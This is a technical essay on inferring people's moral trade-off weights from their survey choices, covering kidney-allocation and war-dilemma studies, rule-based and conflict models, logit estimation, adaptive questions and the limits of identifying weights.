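*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models such rules in two stages. In the first stage, the person edits each feature. She might ignore criminal records, treat dependants as a yes-or-no question, or count waiting time only beyond six years. How she edits one feature can depend on another. In the second, she combines the edited features to compare the patients. She might add up the results, count how many features favour each patient, or go by the most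 important feature on which the patients differ.

Judging by the fitted model, one participant in Boerstler and colleagues' first study gave much more weight to the first dependant than to the second, and considered years of life only for patients with no dependants. A weighted sum can't express either rule, because its weights are constant.

Yet the new model predicted choices hardly any better than logistic regression, which describes each person by a weighted sum plus noise. Cousins and colleagues fitted each participant's model to 70% of their answers and tested it on the rest. They also tested both methods on five simulated people who used rules taken from the interviews.

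| Correct predictions | First study | Second study | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |

The four-point advantage in the last column shows that the method can detect rules like these when people are known to use them. The near-tie in the other columns could mean that real participants rely on them less, or that a rule and a weighted sum rarely predicted different choices for the pairs they saw.

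To illustrate the second possibility, suppose someone always favours the patient with more dependants and considers years gained only to break ties. In the second study, no patient gained more than 25 years. A weighted sum that values each dependant at 26 years would therefore reproduce all her choices, and so would one that values each dependant at 1,000 years, although she doesn't think in terms of either value. Her choices would differ from those of the first sum only if a patient could gain more years than any in the study. For example, the first sum would favour a patient with no dependants who could gain 40 years over a patient with one dependant who could gain none, but she would still choose the patient with the dependant.

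Some rules don't fit any utility function, even though the person applies them in exactly the same way each time. Take the participant who looked at years first and at dependants only if the years were close, and suppose "close" means within five years. Consider three patients:

- X would gain 10 years and has two dependants.
- Y would gain 14 years and has one dependant.
- Z would gain 18 years and has none.

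X and Y are close in years, so she chooses X, who has more dependants. She chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by eight years, so she chooses Z over X. These choices form a cycle, and she would make the same ones every week. Choices can therefore be stable over time without fitting a single utility function.

The model that Cousins and colleagues fitted can't reproduce this cycle. It edits each patient's features independently of the other patient's, so each patient gets a single score, and scores can't form a cycle. The model can represent a threshold on how many years a patient would gain, but not on the difference between two patients. It is therefore still a utility function with noise, though more flexible than a weighted sum.

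The interviews are better evidence that people use rules, but they are also inconclusive. Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how someone might decide, and many said that weighting each feature came closest to what they did. None of the follow-up discussions produced precise weights, and participants often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

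The interviews also suggest why answers change even when people rely on rules. While explaining their reasoning, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that working hours should not count, then found himself using them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. A person who makes different assumptions about the missing information on different days may give different answers while following the same rule.

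### Priorities in conflict

One interviewee chose Patient A and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." It would be misleading to describe her answer as merely a slight preference for A. Flanigan and Si propose that a person can hold several priorities, each with authority over her, and be unable to settle a choice when those priorities conflict.

Their model concerns policies, meaning rules that decide every possible case. It derives an answer to a single case in five steps.

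1. Each priority ranks whole policies and gives each policy a utility. One priority might favour policies that save more years of life, and another those that help patients with dependants. The priorities have weights that add up to 1.
2. For a choice between Patients A and B, take some policy for all the other cases and hold it fixed. Ask how much better a priority rates that policy if A gets this kidney than if B does. The answer is the priority's evidence for A. If it is negative, it counts as evidence for B.
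3. Repeat this for every policy that might govern the other cases, and combine the results into one number for each priority, for example by averaging them.
4. Multiply each number by the priority's weight. Add up the evidence for A and the evidence for B separately, and call the totals a and b.
5. If a + b is below some threshold, the person is indifferent. If it is above the threshold but the gap between a and b is small compared with a + b, she is in conflict. Otherwise she favours the patient with more evidence.

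Her actual answer is then a noisy report of that state.

Suppose someone gives years gained a weight of 0.6 and dependants a weight of 0.4, and measures each on a scale from 0 to 1, with 25 years or two dependants as the maximum. Patient A's one dependant provides 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.20 of evidence for A, and Patient B's ten extra years provide 0.6 × 10/25 = 0.24 for B. The evidence totals 0.44, and the gap between the two sides is 0.04. If both thresholds are 0.25, as in some of Flanigan and Si's simulations, the total is high enough to rule out indifference, but the gap is less than a quarter of the total, so the person is in conflict.

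Now suppose she compares two patients who differ only in that the first would gain 11 years and the second 10. The evidence is 0.6 × 1/25 = 0.024 for the first and nothing for the second. The total is far below the threshold, so she is indifferent. A weighted sum uses only the gap between the scores, which is tiny in both cases, so it cannot distinguish an agonizing choice from a trivial one.

As evidence that people experience such conflict, Flanigan and Si reanalysed the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' interviews for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, and saying that the choice was hard. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight did so on at least two of their three choices. These counts probably overstate how common conflict is. People hedge and correct themselves in ordinary speech, and Keswani and colleagues had picked two of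 the three pairs because earlier participants had wavered on them.

### Priorities about a whole policy

Choices between two patients may not reveal a priority about the whole pattern of decisions, because the choice that fits such a priority in one case depends on what happens in the other cases.

Flanigan and Si's simplest example has two goods to allocate between two recipients. For instance, two kidneys might become available, one after the other, and each could go to a patient from the north or the south of a region. A strongly egalitarian person wants the kidneys split between the areas, so she gives a policy a utility of 1 if each area gets a kidney and 0 otherwise.

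Suppose the researcher asks her who should get the first kidney. Giving it to the south improves the policy by 1 if the second will go to the north, and giving it to the north improves the policy by 1 if the second will go to the south. Unless she knows where the second kidney will go, these two considerations cancel out exactly. The same happens when the researcher asks about the second kidney, so her egalitarianism doesn't affect which area she favours in either answer.

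Suppose she also has a weak preference for the north, where her family lives, with a weight of 0.9 on egalitarianism and 0.1 on family. Only the family priority affects her answers, so she tends to choose the north both times. A researcher who fits weights to those answers will conclude that she cares only about the north and will recommend giving it both kidneys. That policy has a utility of 0.1 by her own priorities. Dividing the kidneys would have a utility of 0.95, with 0.9 from egalitarianism and 0.05 from sending one of the two kidneys to the north.

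Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way, answers to single cases are compatible with any weight on it below 1. Assuming a different weight changes only how noisy the other priorities appear to be, and the researcher has no independent measure of that noise.

A priority that doesn't cancel out exactly can mislead the researcher in another way. Suppose the person wants 55% of kidneys to go to the north and 45% to the south, and dislikes deviations in proportion to their square. With only two kidneys, sending one to each region comes closest to her target. But she slightly prefers sending both to the north over sending both to the south, because that misses her target by less. Averaged over where the other kidney might go, the evidence for each kidney therefore favours the north. A researcher who takes her answers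 one at a time will again recommend giving the north everything, although the person wanted something close to an even split.

Equal treatment raises the same difficulty. Someone might want two patients who differ only in race to receive the same decision. A decision about one patient cannot violate this principle by itself, because a violation is a mismatch between two decisions.

The result depends on people treating every possible policy for the other cases alike. Real respondents may have a particular background in mind. Someone who believes that hospitals have long neglected the south might choose southern patients every time because she is egalitarian. Her priority would then affect her answers, but a researcher could mistake it for favouritism towards the south. If she later learned that the neglect had ended, she would change her answers and appear unstable, although her priorities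 had stayed the same.

A researcher has to ask about policies directly to find out about such priorities. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities first and then using those descriptions to interpret their choices.

### Letting people say that they can't decide

Conflict about a single case is easier to observe because the researcher can offer a third answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose a patient, while the second, of 62, could also choose to "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

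| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could choose a coin flip | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People used the coin for 30% of their answers, or 275 votes. If people who had to choose were tossing a coin in their heads in these cases, the 275 votes would split evenly and the more popular patients would receive 77% of all votes, but they received 83% in the group that had to choose. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip votes would have gone to the more popular patient had people been forced to choose. Dropping the coin flips doesn't reproduce the forced choices either, since the more popular patients received 89% of the remaining votes.

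A person may choose the coin because they have firmly decided that two patients have equal claims and that a lottery is the fair way to choose between them, so the choice doesn't necessarily show indecision. An "I can't decide" option would measure something slightly different.

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much forced choices distort the weights. Their simulated people had known weights on five features, and thresholds in the model determined when they became indecisive. The researchers varied how these people chose when they were indecisive but had to choose. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important decisive priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The error in the estimated weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

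Even so, decisions based on those weights lost on average only between 0.5% and 2.6% of the utility at stake, because most choices aren't close enough for moderate errors in the weights to matter. The worst single decisions lost between 17% and 39%. Forced choices may therefore be good enough to predict which patient someone would usually pick, but poor evidence for a claim such as "she values a dependant at 12 years".

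Allowing people to report indecision also made learning faster. In one set of simulations, about 25 questions brought the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale where the maximum is 2. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the estimation method assumed. Discarding the indecisive answers was worse, leaving an error of 0.34. Having people distinguish conflict from indifference, instead of giving one answer for both, made almost no difference.

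A researcher can learn more from indecision than from a choice. If the person who ranks patients by years + w × dependants chooses Patient A over Patient B, the researcher learns only that w is at least 10. If she says she can't decide, w must be near 10, which rules out much higher values as well as much lower ones.

These gains are probably larger than a real survey would achieve. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real participants might use the extra option to avoid thinking. The simulations also picked each question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far, which ordinary surveys don't do.

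### When noise is an adequate description

A defender of weighted sums can reply that a random utility model already allows for unstable answers. The model adds random noise to each option's weighted sum, so the chance of choosing an option depends on how far its sum is above the other's. People should waver when the sums are close and answer consistently when they are far apart. This is the main pattern in Boerstler and colleagues' data, and the model explains it without rules of thumb or inner conflict.

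The reply is good but limited. Flanigan and Si prove that common random utility models are equivalent to a special case of their own model, in which every priority can judge each case separately and both thresholds are zero. Under those conditions, a person still has one set of weights, and her changing answers only make them harder to measure. Asking the same questions several times and averaging the answers should then bring the estimate closer to her actual weights.

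Averaging doesn't help if the answers change for a systematic reason. Noise can make a preference look weaker, but it can't make most people rank two acts one way when they see them separately and the opposite way when they see them together. For Landy and colleagues' participants, a researcher would need either different weights for each format or an argument that one format is a better guide to what people think. Similarly, if undecided people consistently favour patients like themselves, the estimated weights will include that bias however many answers the researcher collects.

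A lasting change of mind also differs from noise, though the two can produce the same stability score. Someone who always chooses Patient A in the first week and Patient B in the second scores 50%, the lowest possible score, and her average answer describes neither week. Boerstler and colleagues' second study can be used to look for such changes because each repeated pair appeared twice in every session. Noise that varies independently from one answer to the next would cause reversals as often within a session as between sessions, while lasting changes of mind would cause them mainly between sessions.

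A random utility model with one score per patient rules out a cycle in which a person usually chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A researcher can therefore also tell someone who wavers from someone who follows the rule about close numbers of years by repeating all three choices many times.

No such test can detect a priority that cancels out in each individual case. A random utility model would fit the egalitarian's answers about the two kidneys perfectly, and she might give those answers consistently for years, but she would still reject the policy it recommended.

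## Estimating weights from choices

A test for cycles can show only that some utility function fits a person's choices. To get a weight that a hospital or transport agency could use, a researcher assumes a formula for the utility function with a few unknown parameters and finds the values that best fit the choices. In the war dilemma, a person who compromises picks the point where her trade-off weight equals the exchange rate, so one answer reveals her weight at that point. A choice between two kidney patients shows only that a weight lies above or below some value, so the researcher must estimate the weight from how often the answers go each way.

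### Fitting a formula to compromises

Guzmán and colleagues fitted their participants' average answers with the function given earlier,

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ),

which economists call a constant-elasticity function because σ is the same at every bundle. As before, c is civilians spared, s soldiers saved and S soldiers at risk, and each civilian sacrificed saves S/C soldiers. The best compromise follows in three steps.

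1. Utility rises with c in proportion to (α/c)^(1/σ), and with s in proportion to ((1−α)/s)^(1/σ).
2. The trade-off weight is the ratio of these two rates, [αs / ((1−α)c)]^(1/σ).
3. At the best compromise the weight equals S/C. Raising both sides to the power σ and rearranging gives s/c = ((1−α)/α)(S/C)^σ.

In the baseline frame, the estimates were α = 0.61 and σ = 1.99. With 6 million soldiers at risk and two saved per civilian, s/c is 0.64 × 3.97, or about 2.54. The available outcomes lie on the line s = 6 − 2c, so 2.54c = 6 − 2c. The highest-ranked outcome therefore spares about 1.3 million civilians and saves about 3.4 million soldiers.

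Dividing α by 1 − α gives 1.56, which is the number of civilians spared for each soldier saved, according to the function, if every civilian sacrificed saved exactly one soldier. This ratio is not an exchange rate between lives, so it does not mean that a civilian is worth 1.56 soldiers. When equal numbers of each group are safe, the weight in step 2 is 1.56^(1/1.99), or the 1.25 soldiers per civilian reported earlier. At the compromise just calculated, the weight is 2, because it has to match the rate on offer.

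To estimate the parameters, Guzmán and colleagues solved for the number of soldiers saved,

s = (1−α)S / [1 − α + α(S/C)^(1−σ)],

and searched for the values that brought the logarithm of this prediction closest to the logarithm of the average answer. They had 63 averages, one for each scenario in each frame. The formula accounted for 99.75% of the variation in them and typically missed by about 6%. It also implies that the share of soldiers saved depends on the exchange rate and not on how many soldiers are at risk. The participants' averages followed this pattern approximately, which supports the choice of formula.

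But a formula can fit the averages even if it describes nobody. Flip-floppers never compromise, because each has a constant weight. Yet the averages of a population of them would match the fitted formula at every rate if half the weights were below 1.57 soldiers per civilian and the logarithms of the weights followed a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. In the example above, 56% of these people would save all 6 million soldiers and 44% would save none, giving an average of 3.4 million. Most real participants did compromise, but the researchers could learn this only from individual answers. Similarly, the 99% confidence interval for α, 0.59 to 0.63, measures uncertainty about the average, not how much people differ.

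### Fitting one person's choices

Fitting a formula to one person is harder, because her choices may contradict each other and the formula may be wrong for her. *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2016) developed a way to separate the two problems.

The first step is to decide how to measure the gap between a person's choice and the outcome a candidate function ranks best. Suppose the function is √c + √s, where c is millions of civilians spared and s is millions of soldiers saved. In the same scenario as before, with 6 million soldiers at risk and two saved per civilian, the function's best outcome is (1, 4). One person chooses (2, 2) and another chooses (0, 6). Both outcomes are equally far from (1, 4) on a graph, so a method that minimizes distance treats them as equally large errors.

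Halevy and colleagues instead calculate the smallest budget that would have allowed an outcome as good as the chosen one, according to the candidate function. For (2, 2), this budget is 5.33 out of 6, a waste of 11%. For (0, 6), it is 4 out of 6, a waste of 33%. The second choice is therefore much stronger evidence against the candidate function. They select the parameters that minimize the combined waste across all of a person's choices.

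This measure is useful because it splits into two parts. The first is the lowest total that any well-behaved utility function could achieve, which Halevy and colleagues prove equals Varian's index, expressed as waste so that zero means full consistency. This part comes from contradictions among the person's own choices, so no formula can remove it. The rest is misspecification, which comes from requiring a particular formula. The table shows two people who each chose between gambles on 50 budget lines, with a two-parameter formula fitted to each person.

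| | GARP | Total waste | From inconsistency | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 320 | Passes | 13.22% | 0% | 13.22% |
| Subject 209 | Fails, with 114 violations | 5.63% | 2.88% | 2.75% |

The formula describes the inconsistent person better than the consistent one, so passing GARP is no sign that a particular formula will fit.

Halevy and colleagues also tested whether their method predicts new choices. They had 203 people choose gambles from 22 budget lines, immediately fitted the formula to each person's choices by waste and by distance, and then offered each person nine pairs of gambles on which the two fits predicted opposite choices. The waste method was right for 54.0% of the 1,827 choices. Because the test used only pairs on which the methods disagreed, this result means that the waste method did slightly better, not that either method would predict ordinary choices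 so badly. Among the 29 people whom both fits described as preferring extremes to mixtures, the waste method was right for 62.5% of choices. How a researcher measures misses may therefore matter most for people like the war dilemma's flip-floppers.

### From a pair of patients to a probability

The random utility model is the usual tool for choices between two patients. It defines each patient's utility as U = V + ε, where V is the weighted sum and ε is the noise. The person chooses Patient A over Patient B when V_A + ε_A > V_B + ε_B.

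The economist Daniel McFadden turned this idea into a practical method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). He recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. His version assumes that the noise terms are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, according to lecture notes from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The probability that a noise term is below any number z is then exp(−e^(−z)).

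Write d for V_A − V_B. If A's noise happens to be z, the person chooses A whenever B's noise is below z + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−z−d)). Averaging over all the values A's noise could take, and substituting t for e^(−z), gives

P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the logit formula. If the two sums are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's sum is higher by 2, it is 88%.

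The odds of choosing A over B are e^d, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Someone who chooses A over B with odds of 4 to 1, and B over C with the same odds, should choose A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. A researcher can check this by repeating all three choices. Cousins and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the probability of choosing A over C depends only on the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C, and treat logistic regression as a special case.

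Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, also derives the formula from Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call this "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". Suppose a committee is equally likely to choose A or B, and then a third patient arrives who is identical to B. The formula now gives each patient a one-third chance. But if the committee is undecided between A's dependant and B's extra years, A's chance should stay near a half. Wise and Hausman's alternative lets the noise be correlated between similar options. Surveys that offer only two patients at a time avoid the problem, but it arises when a researcher applies the resulting weights to a long waiting list.

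### Turning answers into a trade-off weight

Suppose a woman answers 40 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient has a dependant and would gain 5 years from the kidney. The other has no dependants and would gain 13 years in 20 of the questions and 21 years in the other 20. She chooses the patient with the dependant 16 times when the other patient would gain 13 years, but only 4 times when the other patient would gain 21.

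Let b be the coefficient on a dependant and a the coefficient on a year of life, so that V = b × dependants + a × years. For any values of a and b, the logit formula gives a probability for each of her 40 answers. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the maximum likelihood estimates are the values of a and b that make it as large as possible.

With two kinds of question and two coefficients, the estimates match her frequencies exactly. Odds of 16 to 4 have a natural logarithm of 1.39, and odds of 4 to 16 have one of −1.39, so

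b − 8a = 1.39 and b − 16a = −1.39.

The solution is a = 0.35 and b = 4.16. These values make her answers about 2,200 times as probable as coin tosses would. The trade-off weight is b/a = 12, so a dependant counts for as much as 12 years of life. With 40 answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 10 to 14 years.

The coefficients have no natural unit. If she had chosen the patient with the dependant 12 times out of 20 and then 8 times out of 20, both coefficients would have been much smaller, but their ratio would still have been 12. A small coefficient can therefore reflect noise rather than a small weight.

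With more features and more kinds of question, an exact match is usually impossible, so a computer searches for the maximum. Lecture notes from the Swiss university EPFL show that when V is a weighted sum, the fitted model predicts the same total for each feature among the chosen options as in the data. In the example, 20 of the 40 chosen patients had a dependant and all 40 together would have gained 488 years, and the fitted model predicts both totals.

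In a 2013 draft, Halevy and colleagues argued that random utility models are inadequate for experiments that record each individual's choices, because the randomness is meant to explain variation across a population and one person's choices contain no such variation. This objection is weaker for moral choices. Boerstler and colleagues' participants often changed their answers to the same kidney question, so even a model of one person's choices needs to account for noise.

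### Estimating a group and its members together

Few surveys ask anyone the same two questions 20 times. A researcher could pool everyone's answers into a single logit, but the basic model assumes that everyone has the same parameters, as NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* notes. Estimating each person's weights separately avoids that assumption but gives erratic weights for people who answered few questions, and sometimes it gives no weight at all. If someone always chooses the patient with the dependant, the likelihood keeps rising as her coefficient on dependants grows, so no finite value maximizes it.

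A hierarchical model assumes that each person's weight comes from a distribution for the whole group, such as a bell curve, whose mean and spread are also unknown. One way to fit it is to alternate between the two levels:

1. Start with a guess at the group's mean and spread.
2. Estimate each person's weight from her answers and the current guess about the group.
3. Re-estimate the group's mean and spread from the individual weights, allowing for the uncertainty in each.
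4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the group's weights average 8 years per dependant with a standard deviation of 4, and the answers of two people each point to 12 years. The woman who answered 40 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 years, while someone who answered only a few has one of 4. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the model moves each person's estimate from 8 towards 12 by the fraction

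4² / (4² + standard error²).

That is 92% of the way for the first person and 50% for the second, so their estimates are 11.7 and 10 years. This reduces error on average, because an extreme estimate from a few answers is more likely to be due to chance.

When people with unusual views answer few questions, the model makes them look more ordinary than they are. A bell curve can also misdescribe the whole group. If half its members ignore dependants and half value one at 16 years, the mean is 8 years, a weight that nobody holds. The researcher can allow for several clusters of preferences instead, but then has to decide how many. In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) models choices as imperfect attempts to follow a small number of preferences. She shows that researchers can recover the number of preferences by looking for an explanation that uses few preferences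 and leaves few choices unexplained. Her method applies to a population or to one person who switches between priorities.

### Choosing the next question

Researchers can use each survey answer to choose the next question. Suppose a person's earlier choices show that a dependant is worth between 10 and 15 years to her, and she never makes mistakes. Asking whether she would give up 12.5 years for a dependant halves the range whichever way she answers, and three questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow it from 5 years to about 0.6. Asking about 5 years would add no information, because she would have to say yes.

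If people can make mistakes, the survey software should never rule out a weight completely. It can keep a probability for each possible weight and, after every answer, multiply that probability by the chance that someone with that weight would have given the answer, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Before the next question, it calculates how much each possible answer to each available pair would reduce the uncertainty, averages these reductions according to how likely the answers are, and asks about the pair with the largest expected reduction. This favours pairs for which the plausible weights predict different answers over pairs that people would answer at random whatever their weight.

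Halevy and colleagues' second stage followed similar logic but had only two candidate fits to separate. They took care not to let participants know that their first answers would determine the later pairs, because participants who knew might have manipulated which choices they were offered. Respondents to a moral survey could also have a motive to exaggerate if they expected their answers to shape a hospital's rules.

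Adaptive questions also make a poor consistency test. In the example with no mistakes, every question falls inside the range that earlier answers left open, so either answer is consistent with some weight and the test can't detect inconsistency. The questions are also close calls, which people answer least reliably. A careful survey therefore includes some random pairs and some whose answers the model already predicts confidently.

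### Checking the fit

A logit program will usually produce coefficients even from answers that make no sense. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, warned that researchers can use, or misuse, the model without reference to any theory of choice. If someone tossed a coin for every answer, both coefficients would be close to zero, but their ratio could be almost anything. Before estimating the coefficients, researchers can guard against reporting such a ratio as a moral weight by running a consistency test that random choosers would fail.

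The next check is to estimate the weights from some of a person's answers and predict the rest. People are not perfectly consistent, which limits how accurate the predictions can be. If someone gives her usual answer to a pair 86% of the time, no model based only on the patients' features can on average predict more than 86% of her answers to that pair. The researcher should compare the model's accuracy with this limit and with the accuracy of a crude rule, such as always predicting the patient with more years to gain.

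The pattern of errors can show that the formula is wrong. The woman's fitted weights imply that she would choose each patient half the time if the patient with no dependants would gain 12 more years than the other. If she chose the patient with the dependant 16 times out of 20 at that gap too, no values of a and b would match all three results. She may be applying a cut-off between 12 and 16 years.

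With enough data, a researcher might not need to assume a formula. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give conditions under which estimates from pairwise choices converge on one true preference as the number of choices grows, even when people make errors. Real surveys are much shorter, but assuming a simple formula may not make predictions much less accurate. Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, found that a popular formula predicted choices between gambles almost as well as bounds that assumed no formula.

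A model can predict familiar cases well and still be wrong about unfamiliar ones. In all 40 of the woman's questions, one patient had a single dependant and the other had none. Her fitted weights imply that two dependants are worth 24 years, but none of her answers tested this, and she might think that only the first dependant matters. Holding back a random quarter of her answers would not reveal such an error, because those questions would not include a patient with two dependants either. To test the prediction, the researcher has to ask her about patients who have two.

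## When many weights fit the same choices

A person's choices will usually fit many different weights, even if she is perfectly consistent and the researcher describes her options exactly as she saw them, so that mistaken beliefs and lack of skill play no part. Sometimes more questions would narrow the range of weights, but sometimes no number of questions of the same kind would help.

### Intervals from the war scenarios

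If someone's utility function in the war dilemma is αc + (1 − α)s, where α is the weight on civilians, then a civilian is worth α/(1 − α) soldiers to her. She switches from sparing all the civilians to sacrificing them all when the exchange rate passes that number. Guzmán and colleagues used exchange rates from 1.17 to 7 soldiers per civilian, so her 21 answers only place her weight within an interval.

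| When she sacrifices the civilians | Soldiers per civilian | α |
|---|---|---|
| At every rate | At most 1.17 | At most 0.538 |
| At 2 and above, but not at 1.75 | 1.75 to 2 | 0.636 to 0.667 |
| At 7, but not at 6 | 6 to 7 | 0.857 to 0.875 |
| Never | At least 7 | At least 0.875 |

The α column makes high weights look better measured than they are. The third interval is narrower than the second when measured in α, but four times as wide when measured in soldiers.

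The top and bottom rows each group people with very different values. Every scenario saves more than one soldier per civilian sacrificed, so someone who counts all lives equally sacrifices the civilians every time, and so does someone who thinks civilians' lives are worth nothing. Someone who never sacrifices them might value a civilian at eight soldiers or at a million, or she might believe that killing civilians is wrong whatever it achieves. Her refusal at seven soldiers per civilian already implies her other 20 answers, so they add no information about her weight.

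Better-spaced rates would help with people who switch. The 21 scenarios use 17 different rates, with a gap of 25% between four and five soldiers per civilian. Spacing 17 rates evenly in percentage terms would reduce the gaps to about 12%. For people who never switch, the researcher needs rates outside the tested range. A scenario in which killing two civilians saves one soldier would separate someone who counts lives equally from someone who ignores civilians. For people who refuse to kill civilians at every rate, adding higher rates only raises the lower bound on the weight they give a civilian. With 7 million soldiers at risk, the researcher can't establish a weight above 7 million or distinguish such a weight from a prohibition.

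Even the narrow intervals depend on assuming a weighted sum. The function (1.9c)² + s² is always largest at one of the extremes, and which extreme that is changes at a rate between 1.75 and 2, so the function fits all 21 answers in the table's second row. But where equal numbers of soldiers and civilians are safe, its trade-off weight is 1.9², or about 3.6 soldiers per civilian. Her answers show the rate at which she switches between extremes, but that rate can be read as a weight that applies everywhere only if the weighted sum is assumed.

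### Each choice as an inequality

With several features, each choice rules out some combinations of weights. In the kidney example, Patient A would gain 10 years, has one dependant and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants and has waited three. If a woman ranks patients by years gained + w × dependants + t × years waited, choosing A over B means that

10 + w + 5t ≥ 20 + 3t, or w + 2t ≥ 10.

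The earlier conclusion that a dependant was worth at least 10 years of life follows from this choice only if waiting time doesn't count. If it does, she might give dependants no weight and value each year of waiting at five years of life.

Two more choices narrow the possible weights. She would pass over A for someone like B who would gain 25 years, so w + 2t ≤ 15. Between two patients without dependants, she would choose one who would gain eight more years over one who has waited four years longer, so t ≤ 2.

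On a graph with axes w and t, each inequality holds on one side of a straight line. If neither weight is negative, the points that satisfy all three inequalities form a four-sided region with corners (w, t) at (10, 0), (15, 0), (11, 2) and (6, 2). A dependant could be worth anything from 6 to 15 years. With more features the region has more dimensions, but linear programming can still find the lowest and highest value of each weight.

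The two weights can't vary independently within those limits. If waiting has no weight (t = 0), w is between 10 and 15, and if t is 2, w is between 6 and 11. Reporting only "w from 6 to 15, t from 0 to 2" would seem to allow w = 15 with t = 2, which contradicts her second choice. Another question will shrink the region of possible weights only if its line passes through that region, and a finite list of questions rarely shrinks it to a point.

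### What all the fitting functions have in common

Dropping the weighted sum leaves even more possibilities. Afriat's construction turns any solution of the Afriat inequalities into a utility function, and different solutions give different functions. The person who maximizes √c + √s chose (1.6, 3.6) at a rate of 1.5 and (0.5, 4.5) at a rate of three, in millions of civilians spared and soldiers saved. The solution used earlier, with both λs equal to 1, gave

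the smaller of 1.5c + s − 5 and 3c + s − 6.

Lowering λ₂ to 0.5 also satisfies the inequalities, and gives

the smaller of 1.5c + s − 5 and 1.5c + 0.5s − 3.

Under this second function, a civilian is worth 3 soldiers when more than 4 million soldiers are safe, and 1.5 otherwise. When half a million civilians and 2 million soldiers are safe, the first function gives a weight of 3, the second gives 1.5, and her true function gives 2. All three functions fit both of her choices.

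Hal Varian described in 1982 how to avoid picking one of these functions arbitrarily. The researcher looks for rankings that hold under every increasing, concave function that fits the observed choices. The table compares three outcomes with her choice of (0.5, 4.5).

| Outcome | Compared with (0.5, 4.5) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.5) | Worse | She could have had more than this when she chose (0.5, 4.5) |
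| (1.1, 4.1) | Better | It beats the halfway point between (0.5, 4.5) and (1.6, 3.6), which she prefers to (0.5, 4.5) |
| (3, 1) | Undecided | √c + √s ranks it lower, but both functions built by Afriat's method rank it higher |

The second row depends on concavity, which guarantees that a mixture of two outcomes is at least as good as the worse one. Assuming concavity did not affect whether any utility function could fit choices from complete lines, but it matters here because without it (1.1, 4.1) would also be undecided.

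Varian's approach also bounds the trade-off weight at an outcome the person has never chosen, such as (0.7, 3.8). She could have had more than this on both occasions, so she prefers her actual choices, (1.6, 3.6) and (0.5, 4.5), to it. She would therefore violate GARP if she chose (0.7, 3.8) when either of them was available. At an exchange rate of r, (1.6, 3.6) is unavailable only if r is above 0.22, and (0.5, 4.5) is unavailable only if r is below 3.5, so her weight at (0.7, 3.8) could be anything between 0.22 and 3.5.

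A stronger assumption, that her preferences are homothetic, narrows the range of possible weights considerably. Preferences are homothetic if scaling two bundles by the same factor never changes which is better. The weight then depends only on the ratio of soldiers to civilians. Her choices show a weight of 1.5 at a ratio of 2.25 and a weight of 3 at a ratio of 9. The ratio at (0.7, 3.8) is about 5.4, so if her preferences are also concave, the weight there must be between 1.5 and 3. In *Homothetic Efficiency and Test Power*, Heufer and Hjertstrand (2015) use this assumption to decide more comparisons than GARP alone can. But they warn that real choices rarely satisfy it exactly, so they also measure how far choices depart from it.

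### Features that move together

At a hypothetical hospital, patients gain half a year less of life from a kidney for each year older they are, so a 40-year-old gains 20 years and a 60-year-old gains 10. One committee member wants to save as many years of life as possible. Another considers only age, because she thinks younger people have had less of their fair share of life. Both would always choose the younger patient. If b is the weight on each year of life gained and g is the weight on each year younger a patient is, the hospital's choices depend only on b/2 + g. An observer who learned that total exactly still couldn't tell how much of it came from each weight.

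The difference between the two members doesn't matter for predicting decisions about similar patients, but it does when a 40-year-old with another illness would gain 12 years and an unusually healthy 60-year-old would gain 15. The member who counts years favours the 60-year-old, while the member who cares about age favours the 40-year-old.

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still makes their weights hard to estimate separately. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight in a linear regression is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Matching the precision of uncorrelated features would take about ten times as many choices. Logit models have the same problem, though the exact figures differ.

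A survey can separate the weights by varying the features independently, as Boerstler and colleagues did with random combinations. But some combinations are implausible. Someone who reads that an 80-year-old would gain 40 years of life may assume a more plausible number without saying so, and the researcher won't know which options the respondent compared. Hospital records describe real patients, few of whom break the usual pattern, and those few provide nearly all the information about the separate weights.

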